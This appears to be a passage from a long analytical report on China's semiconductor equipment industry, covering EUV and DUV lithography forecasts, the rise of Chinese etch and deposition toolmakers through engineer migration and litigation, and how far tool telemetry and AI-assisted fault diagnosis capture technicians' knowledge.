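The comparison with 2012 probably overstates Langdao's progress. Its product page lists a 1,000-watt drive laser, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, which would mean 1.5% of the laser's power comes out as EUV light. The first sources that Cymer and ASML shipped needed about 8,000 watts of laser power to deliver 10 watts of EUV light, or about 0.1%, after losses on the way out of the source. A newcomer is unlikely to have improved on this more than tenfold,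 so Langdao may be measuring the light before those losses.

The page also lists over 100 hours of continuous running, or about four days. Current collector mirrors in ASML's machines typically last well over a year. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the two main engineering challenges. Better software might help Langdao's engineers raise the power, but they may have to run the source for eight months to find out what contaminates a mirror in its eighth month.

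Langdao has also built only a light source, which still needs mirrors, stages and a way of handling reticles before it can print anything. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that a South Korean maker of inspection sources could truthfully announce that it had developed an EUV source and printed a pattern (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026). Such an announcement would mean little for commercial chipmaking.

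### Forecasts based on ASML's history

The AI Futures Project's forecast of June 2026 estimates when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use, rather than when prototypes will appear. Its milestones are making 7-nanometre chips with immersion DUV and 5-nanometre chips with EUV. For each, the forecasters measured how long ASML or the wider industry had taken and added that time to a Chinese starting date.

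They did this in two ways. In the industry-level method, they counted from when an industry began work on a technology. In the product-level method, they counted from the old ASML machine that most resembles China's latest one. Each method has an early and a late version.

| Milestone and method | Time it took elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUV, industry | 30 years (first DUV research tool in 1988 to 7 nm production in 2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
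| DUV, industry | 27 years (ASML's first KrF machine in 1991 to 2018) | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product | 8 years (ASML's 2007 machines to one capable of 7 nm in 2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, product | 11 years (2007 to 7 nm production in 2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years (an American-led consortium in 1997 to 5 nm production in 2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
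| EUV, industry | 23 years (the same) | Larger efforts from 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 years (ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to 2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product | 14 years (ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to 2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Both methods rely almost entirely on one company's history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also assume that China will move at ASML's pace, as it roughly has from KrF to immersion machines. ASML took 13 years to get from shipping its first KrF machine in 1991 to shipping its first immersion machine in 2004. In China, SMEE's first KrF machine came in 2011, and Yuliangsheng was testing an immersion prototype 14 years later.

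The forecasters treat the dates as a starting point and list reasons to adjust them. China could be faster because it knows which approaches failed. For example, ASML tried liquid xenon in its light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. China can also hire ASML's former staff, steal secrets, use foreign parts while it develops its own, and spend without waiting for a business case. The forecasters think AI coding agents could already help with the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine, but are very unsure how much AI will shorten the whole effort.

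China could be slower because its suppliers have less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf had when they began, and because its fabs are less experienced partners. A fab's engineers may not be able to tell whether the scanner or another step spoiled a wafer. American controls on other advanced tools could also leave China without a production line good enough to test an EUV scanner on. Chinese companies have barely begun work on EUV resists, and they supply less than 1% of the market even for the two kinds of DUV resist.

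Other forecasters expect domestic DUV machines sooner. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that by 2030 China would have DUV tools made entirely within the country, and EUV tools that were not yet commercial. In September analysts at the bank UBS expected high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years but thought EUV machines unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

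These predictions conflict less than the dates suggest. Fabs could be using Chinese scanners to make 28-nanometre chips in 2030 without reaching the AI Futures Project's milestone of 7-nanometre chips at scale. ASML's EUV machines could be called "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's forecast for EUV fits almost any date for commercial use in the 2030s or 2040s. According to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, UBS judged from patents on light sources and lasers that China was about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before EUV mass production. At ASML's pace, China would reach EUV mass production in about 2041, within the AI Futures Project's range.

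Patents are an odd measure of how well a country can build scanners, because companies can only patent what they can describe. UBS's patent-based method could miss tacit knowledge and unpublished work from secret projects. UBS also looked at light sources and lasers, but optics seem to be the harder problem.

The July news came after the AI Futures Project's forecast and slightly improves China's position. The forecasters expected a machine like the NXT:1950i in 2027. If Aishengna's 2026 machines match that scanner, which ASML was shipping in 2009, the product-level method gives 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036. That one-year gain is small compared with the other uncertainties, and fabs have not yet shown that the machines perform that well.

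There has been no comparable change in EUV. The project's official goal is to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to it think 2030 is more realistic. Those chips would still be only a demonstration. Ahn thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but volume manufacturing is unlikely within the next decade (The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026)).

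### What was missing

In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asked seven semiconductor experts which inputs China most lacked for making chip tools. They put "talent with technical know-how" first and rated it about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined.

The panel had only seven people, and "talent with technical know-how" could mean anything from a polisher's touch to a degree in optics. Still, the low rating for blueprints suggests the experts did not expect written knowledge to take a rival very far. They answered when parts were easier to get, before the export controls of 2022 and before the Shenzhen prototype existed.

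China's lithography projects could have fallen short because of missing know-how, missing parts, export controls or fabs that refused to test the machines. Each cause would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What it would look like | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know-how | A team has good parts but the machine still performs badly | The Shenzhen machine became many times larger than ASML's, but its parts were also worse |
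| Parts | A foreign part gets a project moving, or a late part stops it | Yuliangsheng's scanner has Zeiss lenses, and late Japanese parts have held output at about five |
| Export controls | Trouble starts when the controls do | SMEE was struggling long before 2018 |
| Unwilling fabs | Machines exist but process few wafers | Fabs largely ignored SMEE's DUV machines until the controls cut off ASML's |

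Export controls cannot have been the main reason for SMEE's early failures, because they came too late. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018 and imposed its sweeping controls in 2022, when SMEE had been working on DUV for two decades. For most of that time, SMEE could presumably buy foreign parts more easily than Chinese toolmakers can now, and Chinese fabs could buy ASML's scanners. Few fabs wanted SMEE's machine, so the company got little of the practice that might have improved it.

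The controls have since made parts harder to get, but they have also given SMIC a reason to test a Chinese scanner, because it can no longer buy new immersion machines from ASML for its most advanced production. Huawei has also invested in lithography suppliers and helped to get their machines into fabs. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei was playing "a project management role in China's DUV push". Lin said that a prototype alone achieves nothing, because thousands of suppliers and customers have to move together.

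For immersion DUV, the Zeiss lenses are the best clue to what know-how is missing. Yuliangsheng's engineers combined them with a light source, stages and software well enough for SMIC to test the result, so they evidently know a fair amount about putting a scanner together. They either had no Chinese lens that was good enough or did not trust one. The shortage of parts is therefore real, but it also reflects a shortage of know-how at whichever company would have to make the lens. That know-how is partly skill in polishing and partly built into measuring instruments, and an engineer hired from ASML would probably not have it.

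The EUV prototype is harder to interpret because its builders lacked good optics and had only part of ASML's experience. Installing a complete set of Zeiss mirrors would help show which problem mattered more. If the machine then printed good chips, the optics had been the main obstacle. If it still failed, the team would have to examine the light source or its own skill in making the parts work together. This test is unlikely because ASML bars its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

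The immersion machines will probably provide an answer sooner. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT are due to receive them, and if they run the machines on real wafers for several years, the fabs' reluctance can no longer explain poor results. A rule in force since the end of 2025 requires fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of the new equipment in China. According to Tom's Hardware, this guarantees the scanners customers, but a fab could meet the quota by buying Chinese machines for other steps while still using ASML's scanners. Chinese companies supplied over 40% of the etch and deposition equipment that the country's fabs bought in 2025, but only 18% of the lithography equipment.

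## Why Chinese etch and deposition toolmakers advanced faster

Etch and deposition tools also depend on engineering knowledge that isn't in manuals, yet Chinese companies have had far more success with them than with scanners. The best-known Chinese makers are AMEC in Shanghai, Naura in Beijing and Piotech in Shenyang. Many of AMEC's early staff came from the American companies it now competes with, so its history may offer evidence that engineers take toolmaking knowledge with them when they change employers.

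### From first machines to volume sales

Gerald Yin founded AMEC in 2004. By 2007 the company had an etch tool and a deposition tool for chips of 65 nanometres and below, and planned to have six test machines in customers' fabs by mid-2008 (Korczynski, in *Chinese tool firm AMEC tips equipment, strategy*). By March 2012 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had installed AMEC's second-generation etcher for work on 32- and 28-nanometre chips, according to AMEC's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. Ships Primo AD-RIE(TM) Tool to SMIC* (2012). TrendForce reports that SMIC's founder, Zhang Rujing, has since said SMIC bought at least 800 of AMEC's machines.

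In a Federal Register notice (2015), the US Commerce Department found that export controls on American plasma etchers had become ineffective, because a Chinese company could supply China with enough etchers of comparable quality. Its officials had visited a Chinese producer and a fab that used a Chinese etcher. A trade association of toolmakers, whose members stood to gain from looser controls, had requested the review, and the department compared the Chinese etchers with the performance level in the old export rule, not with the best machines of 2015. Chinese lithography scanners would not have met a similar test.

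Naura dates to 2001 and took its present form in 2016, when two state-owned Beijing companies merged. It sells etch, deposition, heat-treatment and cleaning tools. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) ranks Naura fifth and AMEC 13th among the world's toolmakers by 2025 sales. The top four are ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Piotech, founded in 2010, specialises in deposition and sent its first machine for full-size wafers to SMIC for testing in 2011.

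The table gives the three companies' revenue. The 2025 figures come from TrendForce for AMEC, and from Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) and *Piotech (688072) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) for the other two. The 2026 figures come from 证券时报's *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026) and, for AMEC, from 陈 (2026), *前三季度营收首次破百亿，中微公司归母净利大增241%，股权投资相关收益合计19.4亿元*. A yuan is worth about 15 US cents.

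| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Revenue, January to September 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naura | 39.4 billion yuan | 31% | 31.5 billion yuan | 15% |
| AMEC | 12.4 billion yuan | 37% | 10.3 billion yuan | 28% |
| Piotech | 6.5 billion yuan | 59% | 5.2 billion yuan | 24% |

Chinese toolmakers of all kinds received about 23% of what the country's fabs spent on new equipment in 2025, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. Their share of machines installed was 35%, up from 25% a year earlier. Their lower share of spending suggests that Chinese tools are cheaper or do simpler jobs, and probably both. South Korea, whose chip industry is much older, gets only about 20% of its installed machines from its own toolmakers.

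### What the engineers brought with them

Yin had learned the business at companies that AMEC would later compete with. He joined Intel in 1984 and moved two years later to Lam Research, where he led the development of etch technology for several important products. He then spent 13 years at Applied Materials and at one point ran its etch business (Caproasia's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) Gerald Yin Zheyao*).

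Others returned with him, but accounts differ on how many. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) gives 15 Silicon Valley engineers, while a Chinese article translated in China IPR's *Semiconductor Patent Litigation Part 2* (2018) gives more than 30. By AMEC's own count in 2007, 85 of its 250 employees, about a third, had experience in the equipment industry, and 32 had come from the United States at director level or above. AMEC deliberately hired people of eight nationalities.

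The translated article, a patriotic tribute, also says that American officials confiscated all the team's process documents and design drawings before the team left. Applied Materials later told a court almost the opposite. If the article is right, AMEC started with only what its engineers remembered and could do, and still had machines to show within about three years, which would be strong evidence for the value of knowledge in people's heads.

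Senior managers probably brought a different kind of knowledge from the people who assemble and tune machines. A former head of an etch business knows which chamber designs failed, which suppliers deliver late and how a fab decides whether to accept a tool. He could explain most of this if asked, so it is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. An AI system with access to an established toolmaker's project records might learn much of it too.

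How much migrating engineers helped the other companies is harder to measure. Piotech's founder, Jiang Qian, had worked at Novellus, an American deposition toolmaker that Lam later bought. Naura grew out of Beijing's state-owned electronics industry rather than a team of engineers returning from abroad, although it has hired returnees. There seems to be no reliable count of engineers who moved from Korean or Japanese toolmakers to Chinese ones.

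American law has since made such moves harder. The October 2022 export rules led American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers from YMTC and left many executives in China to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship. AMEC listed Yin as an American citizen in its 2022 annual report and as a Chinese citizen in its 2024 report.

### What the courts established

Several toolmakers have accused one another of taking more than skill.

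| Dispute | Accusation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials against AMEC, California, from 2007 | AMEC systematically stole trade secrets and built competing tools with them | The companies settled in early 2010, with no ruling on the secrets |
| Lam against AMEC, Taiwan, until 2012 | AMEC infringed Lam's patents | Lam lost |
| AMEC against Lam, Shanghai, from 2010 | Lam infringed AMEC's trade secrets | In 2023 the court ordered Lam to destroy a technical document and photos of an AMEC machine |
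| E-Town, a Beijing toolmaker, against Applied Materials, from 2025 | Applied hired two of a subsidiary's employees and put its secrets into a patent application | A Beijing court accepted the case |

Applied's suit came closest to testing where AMEC's technology came from. Applied's employment contract presumed that any related invention an engineer patented or disclosed within a year of leaving had been made at Applied and belonged to it. In May 2009 the judge struck this clause down because California bans agreements that stop people working for competitors, and the clause covered ideas an engineer might have had after leaving, without using Applied's secrets. The law firm Foley's *Enforceability of Assignment Provisions Against Former Employees* explains that the ruling left the trade-secret claim untouched, although China IPR describes the whole case as dismissed in AMEC's favour.

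No judge decided that claim. Under the settlement, the two companies became joint owners of the disputed patent families and AMEC paid Applied an undisclosed sum (RTTNews' *Applied Materials, China's AMEC Settle Patent Dispute*). Caixin says that AMEC spent $25 million on its defence and on audits, and that the settlement proved its technology was independently developed. The terms don't show that, but they don't show theft either, since companies often pay to end an expensive lawsuit.

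Lam's case in Taiwan concerned patents, which are public, so it could not have shown whether anyone had taken secrets. One of the patents covered a focus ring, a part that surrounds the wafer during etching, and the authorities found it invalid because the idea was not new (AMEC's *Taiwan's Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc*). A Chinese court issued the only final ruling on trade secrets in these four disputes. It ruled against an American company, and the account of the ruling in Pan's *Shanghai high court rules in favour of AMEC in its IP dispute* comes from AMEC. The National Law Review describes E-Town's accusation, a reminder that Western toolmakers also recruit from Chinese-owned ones.

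Courts elsewhere have found theft. In 2023, for example, a South Korean court jailed a former researcher at SEMES, Samsung's toolmaking subsidiary, over the leak of wafer-cleaning technology to China. That case didn't involve AMEC, Naura or Piotech.

Theft by these three companies remains unproven, while the lawful movement of skilled people into at least two of them is well documented. Court cases are also a poor source of evidence about tacit knowledge. Unlike someone who copies a drawing, an engineer who avoids a bad chamber design because he once spent a year on a similar one leaves no evidence, and in California he is free to use that experience.

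### Why a chamber is easier to copy than a scanner

An etch or deposition tool processes wafers in a chamber, a sealed vessel fed with gas and electrical power. Several chambers usually stand around a central robot that passes wafers between them. AMEC's early machines followed this standard layout, with up to three chambers. Korczynski thought AMEC's deposition tool looked a lot like one from Novellus, and pointed out that an American company had sold systems with a similar way of distributing gas in the 1990s. AMEC did not have to invent the machine, although it claimed to have improved the gas distribution by keeping the gases from reacting with one another above the wafer.

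The parts are also easier to find than a scanner's. A scanner needs lenses or mirrors of a quality that ASML gets only from Zeiss. An etcher needs vacuum pumps, valves, gas controllers and power supplies. Several companies make many of these parts, sometimes for other industries as well. Some are still hard to replace, as YMTC found when Lam stopped sending it the chucks that hold wafers in place. But no single supplier seems to have as much power over etch tools as Zeiss has over scanners.

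Fabs can try a new chamber without risking much, because engineers can compare its wafers with those from an established machine and go back to the old machine if the results are poor. AMEC had more than 8,800 chambers in production at the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), and more than 9,300 three months later. Dividing its revenue for those three months by the increase gives very roughly 7 million yuan, or about $1 million, per chamber. By comparison, SMEE's KrF scanner, which is not an advanced model, sold for about $16 million.

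In a trial, the toolmaker's engineers install the machine, adjust it and run test wafers until the customer accepts it. This takes 3 to 24 months after delivery (张, 2026, *半导体设备企业三季报*), on top of the 3 to 6 months Piotech usually needs to deliver an order. Even if an AI system designed a better chamber overnight, the chamber would need much the same trial, unless the system could persuade the fab to accept it after fewer test wafers.

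AMEC's large fleet lets it learn about rare faults much faster. A fault that occurs once every ten years on each machine would appear about 930 times a year across 9,300 chambers, so AMEC could collect ten examples in four days. A company with five scanners would need 20 years. AMEC's real advantage is smaller because its chambers are of many types and customers won't report every fault, but even a hundredth of the fleet would produce nine or ten cases a year.

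The result of an etch or deposition step is also easier to judge. An engineer can measure the depth of a hole or the thickness of a film soon after the wafer leaves the chamber. She may have to try many combinations of settings to improve the result, but she knows which machine produced it. A scanner's errors can be harder to trace, because the resist and the steps before and after exposure also affect where a pattern ends up.

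The hardest etch steps are still difficult. Some memory chips need holes that are extremely deep for their width, and a chamber that etches shallow trenches well may be unable to make them. But an etch toolmaker can start with the easier steps and earn money and experience while it works on the hard ones. Scanner makers have less opportunity to do this, because a fab has less use for a scanner that can't align a chip's layers.

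### How much migration explains

AMEC's speed is the best evidence that migration mattered. It took three years from its founding to a first product. Nikon needed about as long for its first stepper, even though it had been grinding precision lenses for fifty years. AMEC had no such history, so its recruits' experience must have made up for much of that. It's hard to see how 250 people without that experience could have designed two tools for nearly the most advanced chips of the day.

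But the different results of those two tools suggest that migration isn't a complete explanation. AMEC released both at about the same time, with many of the same veterans. In 2025, etch tools brought in 9.8 billion yuan, about four-fifths of the company's sales, while thin-film tools for chips brought in 506 million yuan, or 4%. Caixin dates AMEC's first successful thin-film machine to November 2022. Yin's own background in etching may partly explain the difference, though competitors, customers and management decisions may have mattered as much.

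Naura is also evidence against the explanation that Chinese toolmakers advanced because teams moved from Silicon Valley. It has more than three times AMEC's revenue, but no such team started it. Its size doesn't prove that it is as good as AMEC at etching, because it sells a much wider range of tools, many of them less demanding. Still, a Chinese toolmaker could evidently get very large by hiring individuals, learning from customers and combining existing companies.

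Liang Mong-song's career offers a cleaner comparison, though it concerns chipmaking rather than toolmaking. Liang was a senior researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and later worked for Samsung. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets. In October 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, which already had money, fabs and thousands of staff, and could still buy almost any machine except an EUV scanner. SMIC had struggled with its 28-nanometre process, but by the end of 2019 it was producing 14-nanometre chips, and by 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip.

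Liang submitted his resignation in December 2020 but stayed on. In his resignation letter, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had done in about three years what would normally take a company ten or more. This is his own estimate, and SMIC had begun work on its 14-nanometre process before he arrived. But SMIC already had the equipment and the money, so it is reasonable to credit him and the people he recruited with a good part of the change. Nobody has shown that he brought TSMC's files, but a person who has already developed several generations of chips can save a team months by telling it which experiments to skip.

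State money helped all the Chinese toolmakers, and the national chip fund bought stakes in AMEC, Naura and Piotech. That money can't explain why etching did better than lithography, because the state also supported SMEE, the lithography toolmaker, from the start and got very little for it. The money probably helped companies survive long trials. AMEC still spends heavily on development, at 31% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

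Protected demand does not fit the timing of Chinese toolmakers' growth well, although American export controls did give Chinese fabs a strong reason to try local machines. China Daily reports that AMEC's sales have grown by an average of more than 35% a year since 2012, a decade before the sweeping controls. Between 2020 and 2025 they grew more than fivefold, or just under 40% a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. Piotech's revenue almost quadrupled in the two years to the end of 2022, then took three years to almost quadruple again, according to figures from Stock Analysis' *Piotech Inc. (SHA:688072)* (2026) and Quartr.

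Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so the controls may have kept the Chinese toolmakers' growth rates high. Some fabs also had reason to worry before 2022, because the United States restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020. The controls never fully protected Chinese toolmakers from foreign competition. Direct shipments of chip tools from the United States to China fell by over 34% in 2025, to $2 billion, but shipments from Singapore rose by more than 17%, to $5.7 billion. Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst who thinks Chinese toolmakers are cutting prices against one another to win business that foreign companies used to have.

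The controls could not have had this effect without usable Chinese etchers to buy. The Commerce Department had found such machines seven years earlier, and fabs were used to them by the time the controls began. SMEE had the same protection after 2022 but no proven machine for advanced chips. The most likely explanation is that experienced recruits helped AMEC and Piotech build working tools early, the nature of the tools let fabs try them cheaply, and years of use improved the tools enough for both companies to benefit when imports became risky. How many years the recruits saved is unknown, because nobody built a comparable etcher in China without experienced recruits.

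### Where Chinese tools still trail

Even after this growth, Chinese fabs spent about 77% of their equipment budgets on foreign machines in 2025. AMEC has developed 54 types of tool and hopes to cover more than 60% of the high-end categories within five years. In 2024 Yin said that China had achieved basic self-reliance, but that its technology was still not as good as foreign companies'.

AMEC describes its progress more confidently. In October 2026 it said that its etchers covered more than 95% of applications and that its thin-film tools had reached the leading international level (杨 (2026), in *中微公司前三季营收首次破百亿，净利暴涨超241%*). It was vaguer about the most difficult work, saying only that production results for very deep, narrow etching were steadily improving and that its epitaxy tools, which grow crystal layers on a wafer, were still in trials with customers. TrendForce cites reports that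 AMEC's etchers support chips as advanced as 3 nanometres, but such a chip requires many etch steps of very unequal difficulty, and a toolmaker can truthfully make this claim even if its tools are used only for an easy step.

YMTC's experience is probably better evidence. After Lam left, a shortage of new etch and deposition tools held back YMTC's growth, which would have been unlikely if Chinese machines could have replaced all of Lam's.

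Reliability and cost are harder to judge from outside, but Naura's accounts give some indication. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from 42.9% in 2024 to 39.4% in the first nine months of 2026. The company blamed discounts for large customers and the cost of upgrading parts while customers tested its new tools. Piotech's margin rose by more than eight percentage points in the same nine months, partly, it said, because new machines had reached volume production. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) concludes that the industry has largely shown it can build the tools and now has to show it can do so profitably.

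Parts have also become harder to get. Naura's sales grew by only 1.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and it said shortages of certain materials were delaying some deliveries. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports record orders across the industry and the same difficulty in getting components. When AMEC and Naura lack expertise in a whole area, they sometimes buy a company that has it. In 2026 AMEC took control of Hangzhou Zhonggui, which makes machines for polishing wafers flat. Naura had earlier bought control of Kingsemi, which makes machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it.

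## How much of technicians' knowledge sensor data and service records capture

AMEC can learn about rare faults from its 9,300 chambers only if the faults leave a record. Modern chip tools record a great deal about their own operation but much less about the work of the people who repair them. An AI system trained only on these records would therefore learn more about a tool's symptoms than about how technicians deal with them.

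### What a tool records

While a tool processes a wafer, its sensors record pressure, temperature, gas flow and electrical power. The tool also logs its alarms and the settings it used. These data make up the tool's telemetry. Service databases contain a history of each machine's parts and the notes that engineers write after a repair.

Many sensors take a reading about once a second. The database behind *SemiFA* can take in one reading a second for each of hundreds of parameters. At that rate, a tool with 500 parameters would log about 43 million readings a day but could still miss an electrical arc that lasts a few thousandths of a second. Etch tools often also have a spectrometer, which records light from the plasma that gives clues to the gases in it. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that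 the sensors in a real etch process took readings at different and irregular intervals, sometimes with long gaps.

Hu, Marandi and Modarres (2026), in *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, estimate that a fab making advanced chips may store 300 to 800 gigabytes about a lot (a batch of 25 wafers), or 12 to 32 gigabytes per wafer, if it keeps everything. Fabs used to keep only samples and averages. An engineer interviewed by SEMI, the industry association that sets standards for chip equipment, says analysts used to study whole lots, then moved to single wafers, and in lithography now study single exposures.

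ASML's machines and their measuring systems produce several terabytes of data a day, but the datasets are "almost always incomplete", according to ASML's *Data science jobs*. In the presentation *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, ASML engineer Gerhardt (2025) puts the growth in machine data at threefold over ten years.

### Who holds the data

Neither the toolmaker nor the customer sees all the data on a machine in the customer's fab. Under SEMI's definitions, the toolmaker and each customer agree on which data the customer may read. The toolmaker can withhold its intellectual property, and some readings appear only on a screen or an instrument panel. The fab knows its own recipes and how many of its chips work, and it has good reason to keep both from a toolmaker that also supplies its competitors.

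Since 2005, ASML has used a secured link to reach its machines in customers' fabs. Its staff can download files on a schedule and view a machine's screen, but Gerhardt notes that they can take control only if the fab's operator approves.

To learn that a slight change in gas flow ruins chips, an AI system would need the flow data from the tool and the test results from the fab. Learning from several fabs would take several data-sharing agreements. Semiconductor Engineering's *IC Equipment Communication Standards Struggle As Data Volumes Grow* describes how toolmakers may use different names and formats for similar readings, even within one fab. Newer standards, known as EDA, carry more data at higher speed than SECS/GEM, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Why the global semiconductor industry needs SEMI EDA standards*, but using the data still requires permission.

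The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, and the products it covers include industrial machinery, according to *Data Act*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Users of these products have a right to the data their use generates, such as temperature, pressure and flow readings (Taylor Wessing's *Data Act step plan* (2024)). According to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*, the data-sharing rules cover raw and pre-processed data that the manufacturer can readily obtain. A fab in Germany could use this right to get readings from a toolmaker. The right doesn't oblige the fab to tell the toolmaker how many chips worked, and it presumably does little for fabs in Taiwan or South Korea.

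Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn from research. Researchers commonly rescale their data and withhold the actual recipe values in studies of this kind, as *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) explains. Choi and colleagues published figures calculated from their sensor readings but didn't name the sensors, so other researchers can check the method but can't tell which reading indicates a badly etched wafer.

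### From a drifting reading to a working machine

Hu and colleagues trace one problem in a fab, starting with a warning from electrical tests on a batch of wafers. Over several wafers, a reading related to capacitance drifted down while one related to the thickness of an insulating oxide layer drifted up. This made physical sense, because a thicker insulating layer stores less charge. Both readings stayed within their limits, so the fab's ordinary alarms did not go off. The researchers' software detected the problem because it also checks for readings that drift together and keep drifting.

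The software then searched for causes in a diagram in which specialists had mapped how the parts of the process affect one another and how strongly. The diagram allowed several explanations, including poor temperature control, an imbalance in the gas supply and a problem left behind by maintenance. The readings alone could not distinguish between them, so the software passed the relevant maintenance records and past incidents to a language model. The model found that similar drifts had often occurred when the temperature control of a gas supply was slowly getting worse after maintenance, so the software ranked that explanation higher.

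Engineers then took over and checked the temperature control within six hours. Hu and colleagues estimate from past incidents that this prevented a loss of about 10% of the yield.

To make a repair, a technician has to shut off the gas, reach the faulty part, work out whether the heater, sensor or wiring is causing the problem, and replace it. Software can display the procedure and part number, but it can't feel whether a fitting has seated properly. When something doesn't come apart as the drawing shows, the technician usually decides what to do.

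After a repair, somebody must confirm that it worked. *A Novel Out-of-Control Action Plan (OCAP) for Optimizing Efficiency and Quality* (Yeo, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule at a Taiwanese plant for machines that test finished wafers. A repaired machine had to test good chips at least ten times, and a product engineer had to review the results before production restarted. Software can compare such results with a limit, but the engineer decides whether an unusual result matters.

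Software therefore does nearly all of the detection and a growing share of the diagnosis, while technicians still do the repair and engineers accept the result. In this case, even the software's diagnosis depended on a diagram that specialists had to draw first.

### How well software finds and predicts faults

Fabs usually detect faults by setting limits on each reading. Tight limits waste engineers' time on false alarms, and loose ones let faults through. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary limits with two newer methods on 117 lots processed over six months at a fab making roughly 40-nanometre chips. Each lot went through about 1,300 steps, with more than 3,200 monitored channels. They used the engineers' completed investigations as the correct answers.

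The table converts the researchers' accuracy figures into results for every 100 real faults.

| Method | Faults found | Faults missed | Wrong findings | Hours from fault to root cause | Engineer's time per event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits, with engineers sorting the alarms | 52 | 48 | 24 | 15.2 | 72 minutes |
| Language model that searches the records | 78 | 22 | 30 | 8.9 | 39 minutes |
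| Language model plus the specialists' diagram and rules | 81 | 19 | 14 | 4.7 | 18 minutes |

The language model found many faults that the limits missed, but it also produced more wrong findings. Adding the diagram and rules halved the number of wrong findings. So the records contained enough information to find most of the faults, but telling real faults from false ones also took knowledge that specialists had to supply separately.

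The results may overstate how well the new system works. Hu works for a company named after the method, and the data are confidential. A fault that the engineers never traced doesn't count as missed, and if they blamed the wrong cause, as Kasper did with its aligner, the software's answer counts as correct if it names the same cause.

Virtual metrology predicts a wafer's measurements from the tool's sensor readings. It is attractive because measuring is slow and expensive, so fabs measure only some wafers. In one project, ASML estimated how well the layers lined up on every wafer, although only 24% had been measured, according to *ASML achieves virtual overlay metrology and improved yield prediction with MathWorks MATLAB*, a case study that promotes the software ASML used.

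Such predictions can become inaccurate as a tool ages or after maintenance. Choi and colleagues, several of whom work at Samsung, tested this on two sets of 899 and 5,798 etched wafers. They trained their models on the oldest quarter of each set and kept the newest 60% for the final test. A perfect model would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0. A simple model that stayed fixed after training scored about −0.6 on both sets. The researchers' own model, which corrects itself after every wafer, scored 0.96 on the smaller set but only 0.21 on the larger one.

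Most of the improvement came from a simple correction in which the software tracked how far off its recent predictions had been for each tool and chamber, and added the difference to the next prediction. Without it, the scores fell to −0.44 and −0.59. A technician who remembers that a certain chamber etches slightly wide after cleaning makes much the same correction, and neither correction requires knowing the cause of the error. But in the test, the software received each wafer's true measurement right after predicting it. In a fab that measured one wafer in four, the software would adapt more slowly, and might adapt too late after a sudden change.

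Predictive maintenance uses telemetry to forecast failures so that engineers can replace parts before they break. ASML puts the cost of a stopped machine at thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, an unplanned eight-hour stop would cost nearly €1 million. In a talk listed by PyData Eindhoven (2022), a data science conference, ASML staff described models that predict which maintenance a machine will need in the next three months. A support engineer profiled by ASML uses predictive dashboards to anticipate problems.

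ASML does not seem to have published how many failures its models miss, or how many good parts engineers replace because of a false prediction. These numbers are hard to establish even inside the company, because when an engineer replaces a part early, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted unless someone inspects or tests it.

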